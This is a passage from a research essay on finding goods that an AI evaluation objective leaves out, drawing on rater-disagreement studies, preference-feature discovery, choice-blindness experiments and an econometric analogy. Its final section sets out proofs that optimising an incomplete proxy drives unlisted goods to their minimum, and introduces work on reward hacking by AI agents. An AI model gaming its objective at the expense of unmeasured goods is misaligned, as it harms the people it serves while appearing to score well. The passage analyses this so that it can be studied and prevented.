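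Rules can represent a veto, which a weighted sum can't. However, neither kind of model lets a concept count in a reply's favour, so neither can represent a rater who forgives impractical advice because it is kind. Annotator Policy Models are therefore better suited to modelling objections than trade-offs such as the one in case two.

Models that predict each rater's verdict could reveal the omission in case one, because disclosure of personal information is on the list of concepts. If the four objectors' models had a rule about disclosure and the objective didn't, the developers would have found both the missing criterion and the people who care about it. This works only if the list of concepts is longer than the objective's list of criteria.

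Oesterling and colleagues tested the method mainly on five language models acting as annotators. The fitted models correctly predicted 71% to 83% of these annotators' labels on new texts, but caught only 47% to 78% of the texts the annotators called unsafe. The paper gives no such figures for individual DICES raters. The models fitted to those raters may be less reliable, because 54 concepts can form 1,431 pairs, and with only 350 conversations some pairs will fit a rater's verdicts by chance.

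In another check, they instructed GPT-4o to play two annotators: "Alice", who treated content about weapons as safe, and "Bob", who treated content about drugs as safe. The concepts that appeared only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those that appeared only in Bob's all concerned weapons. This shows that the method can recover a known difference when the relevant concepts are on the list. To test for omissions, one could delete the drug concepts and check whether Alice's verdicts became unpredictable or whether other concepts, such as evasion techniques, took their place.

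Rules might also rely on concepts that merely accompany what an annotator objects to. To check this, Oesterling and colleagues had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind each prediction, then asked the same language-model annotator for a new label. In one edit, advice on posting a bomb became advice on posting a gift. The new labels matched the fitted models' predictions on most edited texts. However, some edits only added a note that the text was fictional. The researchers also didn't repeat the check with human raters.

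### What the rules showed about DICES

For each DICES rater, Oesterling and colleagues looked for rules that did not appear in a model of the safety experts' labels. They describe three patterns:

| What some raters called unsafe and the experts called safe | Their diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The user behaves harmfully but the chatbot's reply is safe | Raters misunderstood the task and judged the whole conversation |
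| The chatbot changes the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user | The policy is ambiguous |
| The chatbot asks a follow-up question about a harmful topic | The policy is ambiguous |

The last two patterns could equally be omissions. If the policy has no criterion for leaving a harmful claim unchallenged, raters who care about that will reject the reply, and clearer wording of the existing criteria won't satisfy them. The first diagnosis is also uncertain, because some of those raters may have understood the instructions and thought a friendly reply to a hateful user was itself unsafe. The same rule would fit them and raters who misunderstood the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree on but not why.

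Oesterling and colleagues deliberately used the same concept labels for every rater, so that differences between models would reflect how people weigh and combine concepts. But a rater who overlooked a false claim will then look like one who doesn't mind it. Pan and colleagues' results on MultiPref suggest that this can matter a great deal.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted models to the majority verdicts of demographic groups. One rule, which appeared for Millennials but not for older raters, applied when a conversation contained a false claim and the chatbot was kind and changed the subject. In one such conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot eventually asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials are unlikely to have objected to the kindness. They may have wanted the chatbot to correct the user, but the method's rules can only use concepts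 that are present in a conversation, so they can't express the absence of a correction.

### Disagreements that no rule explains

To measure how much of the disagreement between groups A and B the rules account for, Oesterling and colleagues define the *unique rule contribution*. Take all the conversations that A calls unsafe and B calls safe, and let N be their number. Then

URC(A, B) = (number of these where a rule unique to A applies and no shared rule does) / N

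A value of 1 means that A's unique rules account for all these disagreements, and 0 means that they account for none. Suppose there are 40 such conversations and A's unique rules alone apply to 24 of them. The URC is then 0.6. Suppose also that a shared rule applies to six of the remaining 16. B's own model predicts "unsafe" for those six, so B's verdict is the surprising one. None of A's rules apply to the other ten, so the list doesn't explain why A objected.

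Those ten conversations are the place to look for concepts missing from the list. This use is an inference from how the measure works; Oesterling and colleagues use it to check that unique rules reflect real differences in behaviour. Some of the ten will have more ordinary explanations. The group's majority may have been a single vote, the language model may have marked a concept wrongly, or the fitting method, which penalises long lists of rules, may have dropped a rule that was rarely needed. Developers would have to read the conversations, and ideally ask the raters again, before adding anything to the list.

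A high URC doesn't show that the list is complete, because a rule can use a stand-in for the real concern, as the flat-Earth rule probably does. The measure also ignores conversations on which the groups agree, so a rule that applied to almost every conversation could score well. Two groups can also have different rules without disagreeing much. White raters' unique rules were often alternative descriptions of conversations that both groups had judged the same way.

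### Finding features without a list

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of an incomplete list by deriving the features from the replies themselves. Their method has three steps.

The method first converts each reply into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one reply's embedding from the other's. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that reconstructs this difference from a few active features, learns 32 features for the whole dataset, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". The method keeps a description only if another language model can use it to recognise the feature in new pairs.

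The votes come in only at the third step. With z for the difference between the replies on one feature and ℓ for the difference in their length, they fit

P(first reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

The coefficient β shows how strongly the feature predicts people's choices at a given length.

Movva and colleagues distinguish *measurable preferences*, the features on which the replies in a dataset differ, from *expressed preferences*, the features that predict the votes. If replies never differed in how much private information they revealed, the votes could not show that people care about privacy. Two datasets whose annotators had the same instructions measured quite different things. Replies in PRISM came from 21 models and varied in tone, style and willingness to answer, while replies in Community Alignment came from one model instructed to express diverse values and varied more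 in content. Finding measurable preferences requires no votes, so developers can check whether their outputs vary on a suspected good before they pay any raters.

The features captured a good part of what people wanted. They predicted choices with an average score of 0.672 across the datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model that could use the full text scored 0.766. Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

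A feature that predicts votes is only a candidate for a missing criterion. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability had little to do with those questions. The missing good was probably relevance, and a criterion against mentioning sustainability would make answers worse for people who ask about it. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and the alternative to refusing was often unsafe. Whether developers should treat that preference as a good or guard against it is a question of values, which can't be answered from the votes.

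The method would probably miss the brother's debts. It has only 32 features for a whole dataset, so a rare concern is unlikely to get its own. Even the rarest example feature that Movva and colleagues list occurs in 4% of pairs. The embeddings also leave out the user's question, so they can't show whether the user had already mentioned the debts. They probably don't capture whether a reply is correct either, which is why Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers.

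### One weight for each annotator

Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could let β vary by annotator. They assumed that β follows a bell curve across annotators and estimated its mean and standard deviation for each feature. Annotators varied most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

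When a feature missing from the objective has a mean far from zero and a small standard deviation, nearly everyone cares about it in the same way. If the mean is near zero and the standard deviation is large, a pooled analysis finds nothing, even though some annotators care a great deal. Privacy in case one could fall between the two, with four raters who care strongly and six who hardly care. The objective omits something that matters to those four, but adding a criterion for privacy would start a dispute about its weight.

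Fitting individual weights takes several verdicts from each person. Movva and colleagues estimated a general model from annotators with few ratings. For each remaining annotator, they then adjusted the model's weight on paragraphs, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the same people's other choices by at most 1.1%. The gain was statistically significant, but one layout preference explains only a little of what a person chooses.

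### Residuals that raters share

These methods suggest a more direct test for omissions. It is an inference from the studies above, none of which carries it out. The developers fit a separate set of weights to each rater, using only the criteria that the objective lists, and then examine the *residuals*, the parts of the verdicts that the fitted weights fail to predict. Let x be the difference between two replies on the listed criteria, as scored by rater r, and let wᵣ be that rater's weights. The predicted chance of choosing the first reply is

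p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵣ·x))

and the residual is 1 − p if the rater chooses the first reply and −p otherwise. Because every rater has their own weights, disagreement about weights alone should leave no pattern in the residuals. An unlisted good should leave one, since it affects several raters on the same outputs.

In case one, suppose the criteria predict that each rater will choose reply A with a probability of 0.9, but only six of ten do. If the raters erred independently, six or fewer would choose A on about 1 output in 80, so developers who searched a thousand similar outputs would find about a dozen such results by chance. If only 60 of 100 raters chose A, chance could not plausibly explain it. When each output has few raters, developers can split the raters into two halves and check whether one half's average residuals predict the other half's across many outputs. Averages can hide a pattern,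 because raters who like an unlisted feature may cancel out those who dislike it. Comparing raters in pairs would show whether some raters' residuals regularly rise and fall together.

| Pattern in the residuals | Suggested cause | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters depart from the prediction in the same direction on the same outputs | An unlisted good that most raters care about | A misleading passage that most raters misread |
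| The same few raters depart together on certain outputs | An unlisted good that some raters care about | A reading of the instructions that those raters share |
| One rater departs alone, and does so again when asked a second time | A personal concern | A private misunderstanding |
| No pattern, and different answers the second time | Noise | Too few verdicts to detect a pattern |

A veto on a listed criterion can also create shared residuals, so the developers should try a rule-based model too and check whether the pattern remains. They also need to fit the weights on one set of outputs and calculate the residuals on another, because weights fitted to a handful of verdicts will overfit.

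The test can miss an omitted good that tends to occur alongside one the model includes, and the robots in Bobu and colleagues' study sometimes missed omissions for the same reason. If the model omits privacy but kind replies also tend to be discreet, it will give privacy-minded raters a high weight on kindness and leave hardly any residuals. To detect the omission, the developers would need outputs that are kind but indiscreet, or discreet but blunt.

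Existing datasets are poorly suited to these models. In DICES-350, nearly every rater judged every conversation, which is ideal for comparing residuals, but the overall rating is fully determined by the answers to the safety questions, so there are no residuals to compare. MultiPref records each rater's overall verdict separately from their criterion scores, but only four raters judged each pair.

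There is some indirect evidence of shared residuals. Movva and colleagues' benchmark reward model was trained on many people's votes without rater identities, so whatever it predicted beyond the 32 features can't be random slips or purely personal taste. Some of that advantage may come from combining the same features in more complicated ways. Still, developers could make a similar comparison by training a model on the full text to predict the residuals left by their own criteria. If it succeeded on new outputs, they could run Movva and colleagues' feature search on the residuals instead of the votes to get descriptions of what the criteria leave out.

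### Unobserved quality in the car market

Economists face a similar problem when they try to explain why people buy one car and not another. In the model of Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, a buyer's choice depends on the price, on attributes that the researcher can measure, such as size, and on attributes that buyers can see but the researcher can't. In simplified form, and counting price among the measured attributes, the value of car j to buyer i is

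uᵢⱼ = Σₖ βᵢₖxⱼₖ + ξⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here xⱼₖ is the amount of attribute k in car j, βᵢₖ is how much buyer i cares about that attribute, ξⱼ is the car's unobserved quality, and εᵢⱼ is everything particular to this buyer and this car. Differences in β between buyers correspond to contested weighting, and ξ corresponds to a good that the objective omits. A car that sells better than its price and measured attributes explain has a high ξ. Similarly, an output that most raters reject when the model predicted they would accept it has large residuals shared across raters.

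Berry and colleagues explain why a model should represent differences in taste separately from independent noise. If a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes had equal market shares and the price of a BMW rose, more BMW buyers would switch to the Mercedes, because people who want a BMW tend to like large cars. A model in which buyers' tastes differ only by independent noise would predict that equal numbers switch to each. The alternatives people switch to are therefore evidence about their weights, even when nobody tracks individual buyers.

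The parallel fails in several places. Berry and colleagues assume that observed and unobserved attributes are unrelated, which they call a strong assumption. It would be a bad one for outputs that score highly on an objective. Reply A is more helpful than reply B partly because it goes into the brother's debts, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result implies that training on the listed criteria will tend to make outputs worse on the omitted ones. Petrin, Ponder and Seo drop the assumption in a later working paper on the same method. They instead assume that firms choose a product's attributes to maximise expected profit, which has no direct counterpart among raters.

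The data also differ. Berry and colleagues worked mostly with total sales, so they had many buyers for each car but no record of who bought which. Rating datasets often record each person's choices but have only a few raters per output, which makes ξ hard to estimate for any one output. *Nonparametric Identification of Differentiated Products Demand Using Micro Data* (Berry and Haile, 2022) is a closer comparison. It studies data that link individual consumers' characteristics to their choices and finds that such data can support richer models of demand.

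Unobserved quality (ξ) in the car model is also an average across buyers, whereas a good such as privacy may matter to only four of ten raters. An economist who wants to know how sales respond to prices has to allow for ξ but doesn't have to say what it consists of, while developers who want to add a criterion need to know what is missing. After finding the outputs with large shared residuals, they still have to read them or ask the raters what was wrong.

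## Reasons given by raters and inferred by researchers

A developer might learn from shared residuals that four raters object to something in reply A that the criteria miss, but someone still has to work out that it is the brother's debts. Researchers have tried inferring the cause from the divided outputs, inviting raters to comment as they work, and interviewing raters afterwards. All three methods can identify a missing good, but they can also produce a plausible reason that did not influence the verdict.

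### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues drew up ten categories of causes for disagreement after reading 100 pairs of replies that divided raters in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to measure their agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match, and 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for overlapping sets. The coders therefore disagreed about the causes of a fair number of splits.

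A pair could have several causes of disagreement, so the percentages below add up to about 160% for each dataset. The last two columns are inferences from Zhang and colleagues' descriptions and examples. In those columns, MultiPref's three criteria (helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness) count as the objective's list.

| Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What it looks like | Why that is uncertain |
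|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Omission | Raters may count length as part of helpfulness |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Omission | The same |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Omission | The same |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Different readings of who the user is | Some raters may simply like technical detail |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Different readings of the request | Raters may see both readings and prefer one answer |
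| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% | Contested weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness | Raters may have different thresholds for harm |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Contested weighting of helpfulness and truthfulness | Some raters may think the model could have answered |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Contested weighting | Raters may have different thresholds for harm |
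| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Omission, for example of tone | Raters may find one refusal more harmful |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% | Some raters missed the error | Others may have seen it and cared less |

Verbosity is the most common category in both datasets. In one example, somebody asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply discussed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. An objective with no criterion for length omits something these raters care about, but developers can't fix this by rewarding short replies, because some raters wanted the long one. The raters would disagree on whether a length criterion should have a positive or negative weight.

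Alternatively, the list may be complete. MultiPref raters' overall verdicts were nearly always consistent with their own criterion scores, so the people who preferred the short reply had probably rated it more helpful too. In that case, the raters disagreed about what makes an answer helpful.

The pairs of refusals are more plausible examples of an omitted good. In one pair, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One reply said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologised and corrected the user's assumption. Neither seems more harmful, so raters may have cared about something like whether the reply lectures the user. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge pairs of refusals that had divided raters. When only one of the two criticised the user's request or values, the judge preferred that one 65% of the time and the other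 25%. Developers who use such a judge reward one side of the dispute, even if their rubric doesn't mention tone.

The error category covers mistakes in the replies, such as invented facts, not mistakes by raters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, but their scheme has no category for rater mistakes such as clicking the wrong button. Two replies nearly always differ in length or layout, so a researcher can find a reason for disagreement in almost any pair. Coding some pairs on which raters agreed would show how much the categories explain. If a third of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, length would be a weak explanation for the disagreements.

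Coders can also pick the wrong cause when the right one isn't among their categories. Reply B in the loan example leaves out the private details, so it is probably shorter than reply A. A coder using this scheme might well attribute the disagreement to verbosity, and the privacy concern would be missing from the data. The raters could have corrected this error if asked.

### Comments on AI-generated images

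The 637 raters in *Just a strange pic* could comment whenever they judged one of DIVE's 1,000 images, and they left 5,372 comments. They also chose reasons for the harm from a short list that covered stereotypes, sexual content and violence.

Many comments raised concerns outside those categories. Raters mentioned fear 233 times, sadness 62 times and disgust 13 times, and expressed confusion in 168 comments. Distorted faces and bodies disturbed some raters, although the instructions didn't cover image quality. Others objected when an image didn't match its prompt. Some judged the prompt as well as the image, though they were told to focus on the image, and noted that a racist prompt had produced a harmless picture.

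Only some of these concerns point to missing criteria. Nearly half of the mentions of fear were about images that raters had marked as violent, so the list already covered what frightened them. The next largest group was about images that raters had marked as not harmful. Those raters found the images scary but apparently didn't consider that a safety problem.

Raters who mention distortion are usually complaining about quality. One rater wrote that an image was harmless and the man in it just had "a bit of a distorted face". But another rater interpreted a distorted face in a different image as showing pain, which is a judgment about the image's content. Asking separately about quality and harm, as the study recommends, would help distinguish these cases. If a rater gives a distorted image a low quality score and no harm score, a safety objective doesn't need a new criterion for the distortion.

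Mismatches with the prompt are mostly about accuracy, but the prompt can also change how harmful an image looks. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", raters chose violence as a reason 28 times. Several explained that without the prompt, people would mistake the paint for blood. Raters who imagine a viewer who hasn't seen the prompt are judging a different situation from raters who judge the image with the prompt in mind, so the instructions should say which viewer to consider.

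The most likely real omissions appear less often in the counts. One rater worried that a child hanging from a rail or roof might fall. Others thought that pictures of accidents or of the September 11 attacks could bring back trauma, or felt sorry for suffering animals. A picture of a child in danger needn't be violent, sexual or stereotyped, so a rater who rejects it has no suitable reason on the list except "other".

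The researchers also had GPT-4o label the moral concerns in each comment, using six categories from moral psychology: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. It found moral content in 24.4% of the comments, compared with 7.0% of the prompts and none of the task instructions. These figures don't count omissions, because the raters' list already covered some of the same concerns. A complaint that every criminal in a picture is Black expresses a concern for equality, but stereotypes were on the list. Purity, which is closely related to disgust, partly overlaps with sexual content. The words in prompts that best predicted comments about purity included "nudity" and "naked", but also "religious". A rater who finds an image sacrilegious might well find no category for it.

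Harm scores were higher when comments mentioned care (by 0.79), equality (by 0.76) or purity (by 0.85), apparently in points on the five-point scale. Agreement between raters was slightly lower when comments mentioned care or purity, but only by 0.04 on a measure that averaged about 0.6, so these concerns explain very little of the disagreement. Moral concern didn't necessarily cause the higher harm scores, because a rater who has just given an image a high score may choose moral language to justify it.

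The comments come from an uneven sample of raters. Only 16.8% of ratings came with a comment, and a third of the raters never left one. Another 90 people, 14% of the raters, left more than 20 each and together wrote over a third of the comments. A concern that appears often may come from a few people who commented a lot, and raters who didn't mention it may still have shared it.

### Images of the rater's own group

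Women gave higher harm scores than men, possibly because many of the images sexualised women. If so, the objective might need a criterion for demeaning portrayals. *Just a strange pic* tested this explanation by comparing scores for harm to others with scores for harm to oneself. On average, men scored harm to others 0.36 points higher than harm to themselves, while for women the difference was 0.22 points.

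The researchers then removed 350 sexual and gender-related images. Their measure of the difference between men's and women's gaps hardly changed, from 0.155 to 0.140. For White and non-White raters, they removed 200 images about race or nationality, and the difference went from 0.071 to 0.074. Sensitivity to images of one's own group therefore can't explain most of either difference. The results would fit a lower general threshold for harm or a concern that applies to many kinds of image.

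Averages can still hide strong reactions to particular images. One prompt contained a racial slur against Black people. Every non-Black rater called the resulting image unsafe, and every Black rater called it safe. Overall, though, Black raters gave the highest scores for harm to themselves. The votes don't show whether the Black raters saw a familiar in-group use of the word, judged only the picture, or had some other reason.

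### Interviews with three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised together with the scales for 90 minutes. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, and were each interviewed afterwards for 45 to 60 minutes.

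Agreement was poor on every factor. The researchers measured it with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values under 0.40 conventionally count as poor. This measure also falls when the replies are all similar in quality, so it may slightly exaggerate the conflict. But the experts' average scores differed a good deal too:

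| Factor (5 is best) | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |

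In the interviews, each expert described a different approach. Expert A put safety first and began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether a reply would keep a person engaged and lead them to seek help. A cold or generic reply might be safe, but the person could close the chat and never try again. Expert C emphasised culture and stage of development, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

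The scores match these descriptions only loosely. Jafari and colleagues write that Expert C saw the most potential harm, but they seem to have read the scale backwards. Their rubric gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm, so Expert C rated the replies safer than the other experts did. Expert B, whose stated priority was engagement, gave the strictest scores for harm. The experts may still have described themselves accurately, since someone can care a lot about harm without finding much of it. But the scores do rule out the explanation that Expert C was simply a stricter marker than the others.

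### New weights or new goods

The rubric already includes everything Expert A's approach needs. Two of its eight factors measure harm, and Expert A gives them priority over the rest, perhaps as a veto. Expert B's approach is also mostly a matter of how the factors are weighted, because the rubric includes both empathy and actionability. But Expert B values them as ways of getting people to seek help. No factor directly measures whether a reply does this, and a warm, practical reply can still put someone off seeking help.

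Expert C's approach comes closest to revealing an omission. The rubric has no factor for whether advice suits the user's culture. The top score for relevance rewards "context-specific nuances", and the empathy scale mentions inclusivity, so a determined rater could fit cultural concerns under either. But raters might choose different factors or leave these concerns out.

Different weights can't directly explain the poor agreement, because the experts scored each factor separately and gave no overall verdict. The differences must come from how the experts read or applied each factor, unless their overall impression of a reply affected all its scores. Expert B's scores may show this effect, because those for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.40 for Expert A and 0.05 for Expert C. If the experts had also said whether they would accept each reply, the researchers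 could have tested the weights they described.

The experts differed most on boundaries. Expert C gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values.

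The rubric's wording may explain part of the disagreement. A score of 2 is for replies that lack a disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when needed. A reply that recommends seeing a doctor, doesn't overstep, and never mentions that the chatbot is an AI fits neither description. Expert C could reasonably choose 2 because the disclaimer is missing, and Expert A could choose 4 because the recommendation is there.

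Splitting the factor in two would test this. Raters would first say whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, and then whether it recommends professional help when necessary. Experts A and C would probably agree on most answers. They might still disagree about how much the reminder matters, which would be contested weighting, but the developers would then know what the dispute was about.

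The experts also had to guess who would read each reply. Expert B said that the same reply could help one patient and harm another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." More detail about the user would reduce this kind of disagreement without changing anyone's clinical philosophy.

Three raters are too few to show how common these approaches are among psychiatrists, and each rated every reply only once. There is some evidence that the disagreement is widespread. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, when the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The poll can't show whether they split for the same reasons as the three raters.

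Other doctors also disagree about single criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Each case concerns just one criterion, so differences in how physicians weight the criteria can't directly cause these disagreements either.

### Different answers that are both right

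Two raters may give different reasons without disagreeing. For ToxiREX, a dataset of Reddit comments, Schouten and colleagues asked annotators to identify the main thing each comment implied and then answer questions about it, such as whom it targeted. The annotators of the English comments later reviewed their own and one another's answers and sorted the disagreements by cause.

One comment linked the 2023 earthquake in Turkey with President Erdoğan's turn away from secularism. One annotator thought the main point was that Muslim Turks had been harmed, and another thought it was that Erdoğan had behaved badly. The comment implies both, so the annotators accepted each other's answers as equally correct. Schouten and colleagues call such disagreements *orthogonal*. In *subjective* disagreements, annotators prefer their own reading but accept that the other is valid. In a few other cases, they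 couldn't reconcile the answers.

The annotators initially gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted orthogonal answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Agreement on the whole implied statement was lower, rising from 4% to 43%, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

These figures come from only 47 comments, chosen because the annotators already agreed that each had a toxic implication. People may also be more willing to call an answer correct when they can see that a colleague gave it, so the analysis could overstate how much they agreed. Still, the same thing could easily happen in the loan example. If one objector complains about the brother's debts and another says that reply A is too long, each may share the other's concern but have mentioned only the first one that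 came to mind. Developers who count reasons would conclude that only one rater cares about privacy. They could check this by showing each objector the other's reason and asking whether it also applies.

### How well people know their own reasons

The main objection to this is that people often don't know why they made a choice. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* by having 50 people compare pairs of chatbot replies and, after some choices, explain why the reply they had picked was better. In four of each person's 20 comparisons, the page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked.

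Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. Some praised the reply they had rejected. One person chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and called it "specific and accurate". Some of the reasons participants gave were too vague to match either reply. Others described the reply the person had actually chosen, so those participants still had a genuine reason for their choice even though they didn't report the swap.

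The experiment may exaggerate the problem for raters with strong objections. Participants saw only one reply when they gave their reasons, so they couldn't compare it with the other. They also agreed with the dataset's original labels just 56% of the time, which suggests many had no clear preference. When Wu ran a similar test on language models, the models accepted a false account of their choice more often if their original preference was weak. A rater who rejected reply A because it exposed someone's debts would probably notice if the page showed A as their choice.

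People can also overlook an influence completely. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people choosing between four identical pairs of stockings preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. Raters may be just as unaware that they favour whichever reply comes first. This is a serious problem for explaining votes but a smaller one for finding missing goods, because no developer wants to reward a reply for its position.

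There is also good evidence that people can report their weights. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. Each option had scores on nine attributes, such as the size of the home or nearby traffic. Participants then said how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared their answers with the weights that best fitted their choices.

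| | Homes, study 1 | Homes, study 2 | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to know something about their own choices that others can't work out by watching. The 147 decision scientists surveyed had expected much less self-knowledge, and on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

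People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only about 40% had used a weighted sum of all the attributes, while the rest had taken shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. If raters behave similarly, developers can put more trust in a rater who says kindness matters a lot than in one who claims to have balanced it carefully against everything else.

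However, the conditions were favourable because the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes were on the screen every time. The results support using self-reports to investigate contested weighting, as in case two of the loan example, where the goods are already listed. They don't show that people can identify an unlisted influence, as the developers need them to in case one.

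### Using a reason that may be wrong

The usual reply to the objection is that developers must rely on people's reasons, because there is no other way to identify a good that nobody has listed. This is nearly true. Raters can't name a good by voting, Oesterling and colleagues' rules need a fixed list of concepts, and Movva and colleagues' feature search would probably miss a rare concern. But a single rater can point out a problem that occurs in one reply in a thousand.

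A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the verdict. Suppose a rater rejects reply A because of its tone, and thinks of the debts only when asked to explain. The explanation gives the wrong cause for the rejection, but the rater may still care about privacy, and the objective has no criterion for it. Even the person who defended the wrong reply about Lucifer named two sensible goods, accuracy and specificity, but was mistaken about which reply had them.

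So the same comment can be good evidence that a criterion is missing and poor evidence that its absence caused the split. Developers who want to know the cause have to check the stated reason against the same raters' other verdicts. If the four objectors objected because of privacy, as they say, they should also tend to reject other replies that reveal personal details, even kind and helpful ones. Movva and colleagues did a rough version of this check when they compared annotators' written explanations with the features active in each pair.

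How the developers ask can also change the answers. Wu cites experiments in which people chose one of two faces and were then given the other as if they had chosen it. Those who accepted the swap carried the new preference into later choices. A question such as "Did you mind that it mentioned his debts?" could similarly create an objection the rater never had. It is safer to start with an open question while both replies are still on the screen, and to ask the raters who accepted reply A as well as those who rejected it. Once everyone has answered, the developers can show them a list of other people's reasons. Some raters will then recognise a concern they had forgotten, as the business students did with their objectives, and the developers can keep those answers separate from the unprompted ones.

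## Experiments that change the objective or the output

If a rater says that reply A reveals too much about the brother's debts, developers can test this by removing the debts from the reply and seeing whether the rater then accepts it, or by adding privacy to the objective and seeing whether the objective then predicts the rater's verdicts better. Such experiments are most useful on outputs found by searching hard for high scores, because that search tends to expose what the objective omits.

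### How a search uses up unlisted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for a person who cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person's utility, U(s), depends on all L, but the objective, or *proxy*, covers only J of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits how much of them the world can contain at once. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. A machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

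Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and they add up the four. The squares of the four levels can't total more than 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts at the levels in the first row below, and no level can fall below zero:

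| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Early gains in the proxy score also raise true value, but gaining the last 1% lowers true value by nearly two points because diversity and well-being must each fall from 1 to 0.

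Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the search settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its lowest level in that state. Otherwise the machine could lower one further and use the freed resources for a listed attribute. This may be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very bad. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds if every attribute has diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are met.

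Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a similar result for an AI agent that divides a fixed amount of effort between goods. They adapt a 1991 economic model in which workers neglect the tasks their employer can't measure. The agent acts as if good i had the weight

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the objective lists the good, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

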